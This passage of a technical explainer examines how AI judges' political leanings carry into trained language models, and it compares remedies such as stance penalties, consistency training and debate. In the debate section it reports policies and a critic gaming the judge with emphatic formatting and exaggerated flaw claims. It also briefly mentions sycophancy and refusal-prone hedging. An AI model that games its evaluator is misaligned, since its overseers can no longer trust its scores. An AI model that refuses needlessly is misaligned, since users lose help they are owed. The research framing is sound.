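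In its plain form, the method failed to produce natural text. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way had a perplexity of about 2,344, compared with about 7 for ordinary training. Lower perplexity means a model predicts each successive token better. The formula gives some probability to every possible string of tokens, and most of those strings are meaningless. The researchers therefore applied the entropy bonus only to answers that were reasonably probable under the starting policy, and kept the KL penalty for the rest.

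With this change, the distance between the policy's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, where 0 is a perfect match. Average answer length rose from 108 to 254, and perplexity from 4.82 to 5.64. Entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, even though the method rewards higher entropy. It was lower than under the ordinary penalty in every setting the researchers report for this model. The distance compares the probabilities of two particular texts, and a long text is usually far less probable than a short one, whichever stance it expresses. The smaller distance therefore doesn't show that the policy generated minority stances more often.

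Slocum and colleagues keep the starting policy in the objective but control variety separately. The KL penalty does two things: it rewards entropy, and it penalizes answers that are improbable under the starting policy. They give the entropy part a weight a and the other part a weight b, which leads to

new odds = (starting odds)^(b/a) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/a).

When both weights are 0.1, this is ordinary training at β = 10, and the 60% judge moves an evenly split policy to 98% support. Doubling a to 0.2 lowers that support to 88%, and raising a to 1 lowers it to 60%.

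In practice, they found the best results between the ordinary setting and a = 1, because quality declined as a increased. They had Mistral-7B models write 32 responses to each of 60 political statements and had GPT-4o-mini rate how strongly each response agreed with the statement. With a at twice b, the ratings varied more than after ordinary DPO. Sampling from the DPO model at a temperature of 1.4 gave similar variety but produced stretches of garbled text. The method did worse on easy school math problems, where a model with a at 1.2 times b solved 22% on the first try, compared with 34% for ordinary DPO. More variety helped on hard problems when the model had 128 tries. The best version solved 58% of them, compared with 49% for ordinary DPO.

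Both remedies assume that p describes a population. If 60 out of 100 people prefer one answer, there is a case for training a model to give that answer 60% of the time, though some of the disagreement may be error. An AI judge's 60% describes the tendency of one model, not the views of a population. Training the policy to match it limits how much the judge's opinion is amplified, but the policy still learns that opinion.

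GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward instead. Their method, MARA, adjusts the rewards of all answers that score above a threshold so that the ideal policy makes them equally probable. In the experiment with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, one version raised the number of distinct kinds of answer to 4.62, but the measure based on meaning stayed at 0.193. MARA equalizes the probabilities of individual answers, so a side with more answers above the threshold would still get a larger share.

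Other methods let developers set the shares directly. *MaD-RL* (2026) counts how often each answer occurs and calculates rewards that move those frequencies toward a target. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, propose *stance-distribution matching*, which maximizes reward while keeping the shares of different perspectives close to a target. In theory, the ideal policy has the same mix of answers within each perspective as ordinary training would produce. Training could then reward clear writing on both sides of the rent control debate without changing how often each side appears. In their experiments, reward for one trait rose while the stances on another moved closer to the target.

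Training a model to imitate the spread of human answers can also work. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the shares of people who chose each survey answer. On new questions, the fine-tuned model's average Wasserstein distance from the human answers was 0.13. The original model's distance was 0.22 across the dataset, and adjusting its temperature lowered that to 0.17. A version trained on answers from a game show lost its ability to write creatively. All of these methods require someone to choose the target distribution, and an even split would be a poor target for a question such as whether bleach cures COVID-19.

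### How different models converge

Suppose two companies' models support rent control in 30% and 70% of their answers. Both companies train against the same 60% judge, whose reward gap is 0.405. The ideal formula gives:

| β | Model that started at 30% | Model that started at 70% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 70% | 40 points |
| 1 | 39% | 78% | 39 points |
| 5 | 76% | 95% | 18 points |
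| 10 | 96% | 99% | 3 points |

The models' log-odds still differ by 1.69 because training added the same amount to both. But users see only the percentages, which are now almost the same.

If the second company had used a judge with the opposite preference, its model would have ended at 4% support, 92 points below the first company's model. So the models converge here because their judges share an opinion, not because strong optimization in itself makes models alike. Both companies used the same judge in this case, but two different judges could produce the same result if they had picked up similar leanings from pretraining.

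A shared judge can also widen a disagreement for a while. If the models start at 1% and 5% support, they reach 37% and 75% at β = 10, so the difference grows from 4 percentage points to 38. Stronger training would shrink it again.

The remedies for preference collapse don't prevent this convergence. Under preference matching, both models would end at 60%. With Slocum's weights at a = 1 and b = 0.1, the models that started at 30% and 70% would end at 58% and 62%. Each model would give varied answers, but the two models would give them in almost the same proportions.

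### Measures of disagreement

For variety within a model, an auditor can calculate the entropy of its stances on each question:

entropy = −sum of share × ln(share).

The exponential of the entropy is the *effective number of stances*, which is easier to interpret than the entropy itself. It is 1 if the model always takes the same stance and 2 if it takes two equally often. The auditor should calculate it for each question and then average the results. In the housing example at the start, pooling all the answers would give 2 both before and after training, while the average over questions would fall from 2 to 1.

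The effective number should appear beside the share of the most common stance, because a value near 2 can come from two equally common stances or from one dominant stance and several rare ones. With too few samples, a model also looks more uniform than it is. A stance that appears in 10% of a model's answers will be absent from five samples 59% of the time, but from 50 samples less than 1% of the time.

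For the difference between two models, the simplest measure is the *total variation distance*: add up the absolute differences between their shares of each stance and halve the result. The *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, which *MaD-RL* uses as one of its training objectives, is

½ × KL(P ‖ M) + ½ × KL(Q ‖ M),

where P and Q are the two models' stance distributions and M is their average. It runs from 0 to ln 2, about 0.69. For stances on an ordered scale, the Wasserstein distance from Elle's audit is the better choice.

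An auditor comparing many models can also report the share of questions on which all of them have the same most common stance. This measure is easy to explain but crude, since a model that expresses support in 51% of its answers counts as agreeing with one that does so in 99%. The share also needs to be compared with the agreement expected by chance. If five models each favored support on 70% of questions, independently of one another, all five would still agree on 17% of the questions.

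Here are the measures for the two models trained at β = 10:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of stances, model from 30% | 1.84 | 1.18 |
| Effective number of stances, model from 70% | 1.84 | 1.04 |
| Total variation distance | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.082 | 0.006 |
| Same most common stance | No | Yes |

Disagreement can fall because models have improved, as when every model comes to reject bleach as a cure. An auditor should therefore report factual questions separately from contested ones. Even on a contested question, some of the answers that disappear may have been bad ones. Suppose answers opposing rent control fall from 50% of the total to 35%, and all the lost answers relied on false claims. Training has then removed errors, even though one side has lost more answers than the other.

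Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, make this separation for tasks with checkable answers by comparing the loss of variety among all answers with the loss among correct ones. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained when they looked only at correct answers. On short programming problems, only 38% remained, so most of the apparent narrowing there came from the removal of mistakes. A fact-checker could serve a similar purpose on contested questions if it checks specific claims and not conclusions.

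### Do the studies isolate the judge?

The best-known evidence that models resemble each other comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang and colleagues. They asked each of 25 models 50 times to write a metaphor involving time and reported that the responses formed two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". They also measured the similarity between responses to the same prompt and treated a score of 0.8 as a sign of convergence.

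Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the responses, weavers in 13.6%, and many other metaphors less often. In responses from 43 models that the original team supplied, the figures were 90.2% for rivers and 3.3% for weavers. So there was one dominant idea, not two, and time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. They also found that 20–32% of pairs of responses with different ideas had similarity scores above 0.8 because both answered the same prompt. Pairs from the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared prompt doesn't explain all of their similarity.

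Both studies compare finished models, so neither tests whether training against a judge makes models alike. The models may be alike because of shared pretraining text, training on one another's answers, similar judges or the prompt itself. Neither study has a human baseline, and people given the same prompt might also compare time to a river. The similarity scores are also a poor guide to stances, since two essays about rent control can use much the same words and reach opposite conclusions.

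Karouzos and colleagues come closer by following variety through each stage of training. They tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, with 16 answers to each prompt. The table shows changes in variety of meaning as a percentage of the base model's:

| Line of models | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
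| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss came from imitation. The reinforcement learning in the Think and Instruct lines used rewards that a program could check, so the small changes there are weak evidence about the effect of AI judges. An AI judge supplied some of the preference pairs for Instruct's DPO stage, where variety fell by 23 points. But the judge may not explain that drop, because the stage also differed from Think's in other ways and Instruct had more variety left to lose.

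On PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested topics, the variety of meaning in the Think line's answers fell by 78%. But a separate test for contradictions found that Think's answers still often contradicted one another, more often than Instruct's did. The researchers couldn't tell whether these contradictions reflected different views or just inconsistency. A large fall in variety of meaning therefore doesn't prove that a model's answers no longer disagree with one another.

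Dierking and colleagues isolated the effect of the training signal's direction. For each of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism, they trained one copy of a model toward each end, making 12 runs per model. The questions described everyday decisions with two reasonable options. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 with SFT, and also used DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and reinforcement learning with a reward model on Llama-3.1.

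Under SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions after a small fraction of the first pass through the data. This happened in both directions on all six dimensions, including in areas of life that the training had left out. More steps or a larger β strengthened the effect. Since only the favored side changed between paired runs, the training signal must have caused the difference. But the labels usually favored one side every time, and they didn't come from an AI judge with a slight preference, so these results don't show how quickly models would collapse under a judge that favors one side 60% of the time.

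These models also became worse at taking the other side when a prompt explicitly told them to, a loss that counts of stances don't measure. In most failures, the model could no longer identify which option matched the requested view. Refusals accounted for only a small share. Training on that identification task alone restored much of the lost ability while mostly preserving the model's default stance. A policy that supports rent control 99% of the time is less worrying if it can still write a good case against it, so auditors should ask the policy to argue each side of a question and report how often it follows both requests.

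### When feedback pushes models apart

The experiments by Törnberg and colleagues, with simulated Democrats and Republicans as the source of feedback, show the opposite of convergence. In one test, the researchers varied how much of the feedback for each copy of a 0.5-billion-parameter model came from the whole population instead of its own party's users:

| Feedback from the whole population | Questions answered differently |
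|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

Each figure comes from one run, but the trend is clear. A common source of feedback made the models alike, and a judge shared by several companies would probably have the same effect. The comparison isn't exact, because the pooled feedback still contained the population's disagreements, which a single judge's scores would lack.

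Whether real users would drive models apart depends on whether different groups choose different models. In an earlier experiment that Törnberg and colleagues draw on, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to pick Grok, and Democrats were more likely to pick Claude, even when accurate answers earned them money. The researchers then simulated repeated rounds of choice and training, and the models drifted further apart as each learned from its own users. Real models may not follow the simulation, partly because companies can balance or pool their feedback. A company that trains on both user ratings and an AI judge's rewards may be pushing its model away from other models and toward the judge's opinions at the same time, and no one has measured which effect is stronger.

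A single model can also learn to give different groups of users different answers. After training on examples that named the user's party, Mistral-7B gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to 19–24% of new questions. A smaller Qwen model did so on only 3–4%. An auditor who mixed prompts from both groups could find plenty of variety in a model that tailors its answers by party, even though each user mostly heard their own side. Auditors should therefore measure entropy over repeated answers to the same prompt, with no information about who is asking.

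## Keeping the judge's opinions out of the trained policy

A training team can change the judge, the questions it scores, the reward, or the labels the reward is based on. Most of these measures are meant to keep the policy's stance on rent control where it was before training. People disagree about whether that is the right goal, and this dispute is discussed after the methods.

### Using several judges

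Averaging several judges' scores also averages their reward gaps. Gaps of +0.405 and −0.405 cancel out, but gaps of +0.3, +0.4 and +0.5 average +0.4, and adding more judges like these won't bring the average closer to zero. Averaging therefore removes only the leanings that the judges don't share. Judges probably do share some, since Fulay and colleagues found that all three of the existing reward models they tested favored the left.

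In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) averaged eight votes from the same judge on each solution to a mathematics problem, but the policy still learned to exploit the judge's errors.

With GRPO, a panel can even strengthen an opinion that its members share, because averaging their scores measures both quality and the shared opinion more precisely. In the earlier example, a gap of 0.405 and noise with a standard deviation of 2 gave the two stances average advantages that differed by 0.20. If the noise is each judge's own random error, averaging three judges' scores cuts the standard deviation to 1.15 and raises the difference to 0.35.

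Majority voting has a similar problem. If three judges each independently pick the supporting answer in 60% of pairs, the majority picks it in 65%, and with nine judges this rises to 73%. Averaging the judges' probabilities keeps the figure at 60%.

Judges from different companies may be less varied than they seem. In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed 92% of the time on whether a model had treated two opposing political requests even-handedly. Human graders in a similar test agreed 85% of the time. The higher agreement rate doesn't show whether the two models followed the instructions more carefully than people do or made the same mistakes.

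A team therefore has to choose judges by their measured gaps. If one judge has a gap of +0.405 on rent control and another has −0.2, weighting them one third and two thirds nearly cancels the gaps. The same weights may not cancel the gaps on the death penalty, so each topic needs its own weights. The judges' scores also need a common scale, or the judge with the widest spread will dominate the combined reward.

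A judge from another model family is also useful because transfer through unrelated text was much weaker when the judge wasn't a copy of the policy, but developers still have to measure that judge's view of rent control. No known experiment has trained a policy against a politically mixed panel of judges and then counted the policy's stances.

### Changing what the judge scores

A team can also give every answer to a contested question the same reward. Under GRPO, no answer then has an advantage over the others, so only the KL penalty, if there is one, acts on those prompts. But this doesn't teach the policy to answer such questions well, and it doesn't remove any leaning the policy acquired in SFT. Rewards on neighboring subjects can also still influence the policy's answers, as the experiment by Törnberg and colleagues showed.

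Another option is to keep the questions but score accuracy and coverage instead of overall quality. For rent control, a rubric could list five considerations on each side, such as security for current tenants and the effect on new construction. If the reward is the average coverage of the two sides, an answer with five supporting points and one opposing point scores the same as an answer with three of each. If the reward is the lower of the two coverage scores, the first answer gets 1 out of 5 and the second gets 3.

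OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a grader of roughly this kind. It marks an answer down for dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other when the user hasn't asked for that, or refusing without a valid reason. A judge's opinions can still affect the grades because, even without deciding whether rent control is a good idea, it has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate enough to need coverage.

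### How OpenAI and Anthropic test for even-handedness

OpenAI says it built this evaluation both to test and to train its models, but it gives no details of the training. The test has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wording that ranges from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking, which was also one of the models tested, graded the answers from 0 to 1, where higher means more biased. The GPT-5 models' scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models. Even the reference answers, which OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity, didn't score zero.

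OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use show signs of political bias. That percentage is of all responses, including recipes and computer code. If one response in 1,000 concerned politics, 0.01% of all responses would equal 10% of the political ones.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Character* (2024) describes character training, in which Claude wrote messages relevant to a chosen trait, produced several responses to each, and ranked the responses by how well they fit its traits. Anthropic then trained a preference model on the rankings. One of the political traits it published later is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Since Claude does the ranking, its own idea of what sounds conservative or liberal helps determine which responses it ranks highest. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) confirms that Anthropic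 still uses character training to instill political traits like this one.

Anthropic's test uses 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the main grader. A model scores well if it helps both sides equally. In 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

Anthropic repeated part of the test with GPT-5 as the grader. *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes judged a pair even-handed when one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Two graders can therefore agree on most pairs and still give one model quite different scores.

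The later Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% in Anthropic's test. Phan and colleagues measured 90% using Anthropic's public prompts. A different grader or system prompt could explain the difference.

None of these scores measures the drift that concerns a training team. A policy could write equally good essays arguing for tenants and for landlords, get 100% on Anthropic's test, and still support rent control in 95% of its answers when asked about it directly. In their accounts, neither company compares the same model just before and just after training for even-handedness, so the effect of that training is unknown.

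### Subtracting the judge's preference

If the judge scores answers that support rent control too high by a known amount, the team can subtract that amount from their scores. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from making a trait like this support more common.

Let λ be the penalty on every supporting answer. In the covariance theorem, M is the average of exp(β × reward) among answers with a given stance, so the penalty multiplies M for support by exp(−β × λ). Support stays at its starting level when the two averages are equal:

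M for support × exp(−β × λ) = M for opposition.

Solving for the penalty gives

λ = (1/β) × ln(M for support / M for opposition),

which is the effective gap from the earlier calculation. In the running example, every supporting answer scores 0.405 higher than its counterpart, so λ is 0.405 at every β.

Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all policies that keep support from rising, the corrected one is the closest in KL divergence to the policy ordinary training would have produced. The KL divergence between two policies has one part for how they divide their answers between the stances and another for the mix of answers within each stance. The penalty reduces the probability of all supporting answers by the same factor relative to opposing ones, so the mix within each stance is exactly what ordinary training would have produced. For example, training still makes clear supporting answers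 more likely relative to muddled ones. The division between stances changes only as much as needed to keep support from rising.

The formula never lets the penalty fall below zero because it is meant only to stop sycophancy from increasing. A team that wants to prevent movement in either direction should allow negative values. If the policy also gives neutral answers, support and opposition need separate corrections, each relative to neutral.

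The team also has to decide which gap to remove. In the set of natural answers, supporting answers scored 0.6 higher, but only 0.405 of that came from the judge's opinion, and the rest came from better arguments. Applying the formula to those answers gives a penalty of 0.6, which cancels both effects and holds support at 50%. A penalty of 0.405 removes only the effect of the judge's opinion, so at β = 5 support still rises to 73%, as it would under a neutral judge.

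Calculating a penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that keeps the average level of the trait from rising. The average can stay level even when the policy shifts a lot on individual topics. For the judge with a gap of +2.197 on questions about tenants and −0.847 on questions about construction, a single penalty of 0.675 leaves gaps of +1.522 and −1.522. At β = 5, an evenly split policy would end at more than 99.9% support on questions about tenants and less than 0.1% on questions about construction, while its average stayed at 50%. Using a separate penalty for each topic avoids this.

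The main weakness is the stance detector, the model that decides which answers get the penalty. Suppose it is right about 92% of supporting answers and 92% of opposing ones, with errors unrelated to quality. The ideal policy that started at 50% support then ends as follows:

| | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Support with no penalty | 88% | 98% |
| Support with the penalty and this detector | 62% | 86% |
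| Share of supporting answers that the detector misses | 40% | 83% |

Before training, the detector missed 8% of supporting answers. Those answers aren't penalized, so training makes them more common, and stronger training undoes most of the correction. The detector's accuracy before training is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy afterward.

Shapira and colleagues warn that answers often convey a stance through selective framing, and that neutrality can be hard to tell from mild endorsement. A stance detector could be a prompted model, a small classifier, or a probe that reads the policy's internal activations. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their own minimal penalty in training, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

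### Rewarding equal treatment of both sides

Political Consistency Training, which Phan and colleagues used on Qwen3-14B, gives Gemini 3.1 Pro two different judge prompts. The method doesn't require a measured gap.

Half of the 1,000 training prompts are requests to rate how good or bad a left-wing or right-wing position is. The helpfulness judge scores each answer from 0 to 5, and the reward runs from −4 for a refusal to +2 for a direct and thoughtful answer. This judge never compares the two sides. The policy becomes consistent by learning to help with every request.

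The other half ask the policy to "tell me about" a topic. The sentiment judge places the answer between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example, called *anchors*, and also rates how helpful it is. The reward is the product of a framing score and a helpfulness score:

| Framing | Broken answer | Fence-sitting | Substantive help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Somewhat left or right | 0 | 2 | 6 |
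| Strongly left or right | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Multiplying the scores means that a useless answer gets no reward for balance, but a noncommittal answer still gets a slightly higher reward than a helpful but strongly one-sided one. Phan and colleagues say that training for balanced framing alone leads to hedging and refusals, while training for helpfulness alone leads the policy to adopt whatever slant the prompt suggests.

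Other graders also found large gains in consistency. After training, GPT-5.5 scored the model's consistency of framing at 61.5%, compared with 59.8% from Claude Opus 4.7, 56.6% from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 45.2% from DeepSeek V4 Pro. All four had scored the original model between 17% and 23%. On Anthropic's public prompts, the model's even-handedness rose from 82% to 98%.

The training also changed the model's own policy preferences, which the reward didn't directly target. On an axis that Phan and colleagues took from simulated preferences of American politicians, the model moved from −8.1 to −5.0. Joe Biden is at −9.4 on this axis and Mitt Romney at +9.5.

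A system prompt helped much less. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness, its consistency of framing rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its helpfulness score fell from 64.3% to 52.4%.

Gemini's anchors still define what counts as balanced, so the policy would inherit any asymmetry between them, as Phan and colleagues acknowledge. They audited four models as possible anchor writers. About 98% of Gemini's pairs were usable, compared with 45% of GPT-5.5's, many of which contained two anchors that barely differed. But the audit checked whether each anchor leaned in the intended direction and whether the two were easy to tell apart, so a pair could pass without its anchors being equally far from the center. Anchors written and labeled by people from both sides would be a better test, but the researchers haven't tried them.

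### Correcting the judge with human labels

A team can also compare the judge with people on a small sample and use the difference to correct the judge's results on a larger set, which avoids having to define balance. Suppose a judge picks the supporting response in 60% of a large set of matched pairs. On 240 other pairs, the judge picks it 61% of the time and people pick it 52% of the time. The judge's estimated bias is 9 points, so the corrected figure for the large set is 51%.

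Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply this idea to DPO. Their method trains the policy to minimize

loss on the AI labels − average of w × (loss with the AI label − loss with the human label).

The second term comes from pairs labeled by both the judge and people. The weight w corrects for differences between the two sets of answers, and is larger for pairs that the model that wrote the AI-labeled answers would have been more likely to write. When the judge and the people agree on a pair, the two losses are equal and the pair adds nothing to the correction.

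The researchers tested three artificial biases and replaced 20% of the AI labels with clean ones. The table compares ordinary DPO on the mixed labels, their corrected version, and DPO on clean labels only. The first row shows the average sentiment score, and the other two rows show win rates.

| Task | What the biased judge favored | Mixed labels | Corrected | Clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
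| Positive film reviews | The first answer, when scores were close | 92.6% | 95.6% | 97.5% |
| Summaries | Longer answers | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | Answers the judge itself would be likely to write | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The correction closed about 61% of the gap between mixed and clean labels for film reviews, 29% for summaries and 35% for dialogue. For summaries, it helped somewhat even when only 5% of the labels were clean. Each result comes from a single trained policy, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

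A model supplied the "human" labels in all three tasks, so the experiments provide less evidence about human opinion than the method's name for these labels suggests. For summaries and dialogue, that model was Claude Haiku 5.5, which also graded the results in the table. When a GPT model graded the dialogue answers instead, the improvement was only 1.6 points, with a margin of error of 1.9 points on each score. The experiments also didn't include any political biases.

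For opinions, the difficulty is getting enough human labels on the relevant pairs. If 2% of 60,000 pairs contain opposing political stances and people label a fifth of all the pairs, only 240 of their labels are on pairs with opposing stances. If the judge and the people disagree on 30% of those, the corrected 51% has a 95% interval of about 44% to 58%. It would be better to spend the labeling budget on pairs with opposing stances, with enough on each topic to estimate the judge's bias on that topic separately.

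This correction also replaces the judge's opinion with the labelers'. If 70% of them favor rent control, the corrected reward will be higher for answers that support it, and strong optimization will amplify the labelers' preference just as it would the judge's.

### Adding a critic

Debate training keeps the judge but gives it more to read. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the same policy acted as a generator, which wrote a solution to a mathematics problem, and as a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's was the remaining share.

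Without a critic, the judge's verdicts became less accurate during training, and the policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% before falling. With a critic, the accuracy of the verdicts stayed about the same, and the policy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. A policy trained on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered roughly 2 points, or about 45%, of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers. The policy learned more slowly with a critic, partly because half of each batch went to training the critic.

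The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, reports that the critic used bold type and capital letters and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. Accuracy collapsed when the critic's visible text had no limit, so the researchers had to restrict it, to at most 150 words in the successful runs.

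Kenton and colleagues list subjective value judgments among the tasks where such methods are most needed, but the result may not carry over to them. A critic can point to an error in a wrong solution but not in a correct one, so criticism should lower the scores of wrong solutions more. But in the rent control debate, both sides face serious objections. If a critique lowers every answer's score by the same amount, the gap remains 0.405. If it lowers the scores of supporting answers by 0.3 and opposing answers by 0.5, because the judge finds objections to rent control less convincing, the gap grows to 0.605. Zahraei and colleagues found a bias in judges of persuasiveness that makes this a realistic worry.

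A critic might still help a judge that scores accuracy and coverage by pointing out a false claim about rents or a missing argument about construction. The judge could check either without deciding which side is right about the policy. Nobody has tested this. For tasks without an answer key, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful model as a stand-in for the truth. On a contested question, that would only measure agreement with the more powerful model.

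### Which stance to aim for

Each method has a target built into it. The minimal penalty preserves the starting policy's stance, consistency training aims for a midpoint, and human labels aim for the preferences of the people who gave them. With a reliable stance detector, a team could use the penalty to reach any of these:

penalty = gap − (1/β) × ln(target odds / starting odds).

If support starts at 50% and β = 5, a penalty of 0.405 keeps it there. If the target is instead 58%, to match the share of the public in favor, the penalty is 0.341. The same calculation works for any target, so it gives no reason to choose one over another.

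OpenAI aims for neutrality, arguing that people use ChatGPT to learn and need to trust it to be objective. Anthropic argues that a model that favors certain views fails to respect users' independence. AI companies also face political pressure to make their models neutral. Fortune (2025) reports that President Trump signed an order in July 2025 barring federal agencies from buying AI systems that sacrifice accuracy to "ideological agendas".

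The objections to neutrality are that it is hard to define and isn't free of values. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that training a model to hold "middle" views still trains it to accept a single political outlook. It also warned that a model trained to deny having opinions would seem more objective than it is. Claude's later traits require it not to volunteer opinions, which is different from denying that it has any. Phan and colleagues count false balance, which gives a fringe view the same weight as a consensus, as bias.

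Hagendorff, quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 has 30% less political bias*, raises the stronger objection that researchers who treat left-leaning tendencies as a problem are in effect arguing against alignment, because they encourage models to violate the principles of being helpful, honest and harmless. This argument is somewhat persuasive when the disputed claim is factual or the harm is clear, but much less so on rent control, where honest people who want to avoid harm can still disagree.

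Matching the public's spread of opinion, using the methods described earlier, would keep minority views from disappearing. But someone has to decide whether to match the opinions of a city, a country or all users. A person who asks only once would also get one side at random, even if the proportions were right across thousands of users. For a question like rent control, an answer that explains both sides seems a better default. Phan and colleagues mention another possible target, the conclusions of a representative citizens' assembly. The method they cite simulates the assembly with language models, which would bring back the problem of the models' own opinions.

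The remaining option is to choose some values openly and use the judge to train them into the policy. Bai and colleagues did this when they wrote principles for their feedback model. Few people would object to some of these values, such as a preference against drinking bleach. Outsiders can criticize values that are chosen openly, but they still have no say in the choice, and a widely used model can spread one company's values to many people. A developer who does this could publish the judge's measured gaps and mark which ones it kept on purpose and which it tried to remove, so that an auditor could tell intended values from accidental ones.
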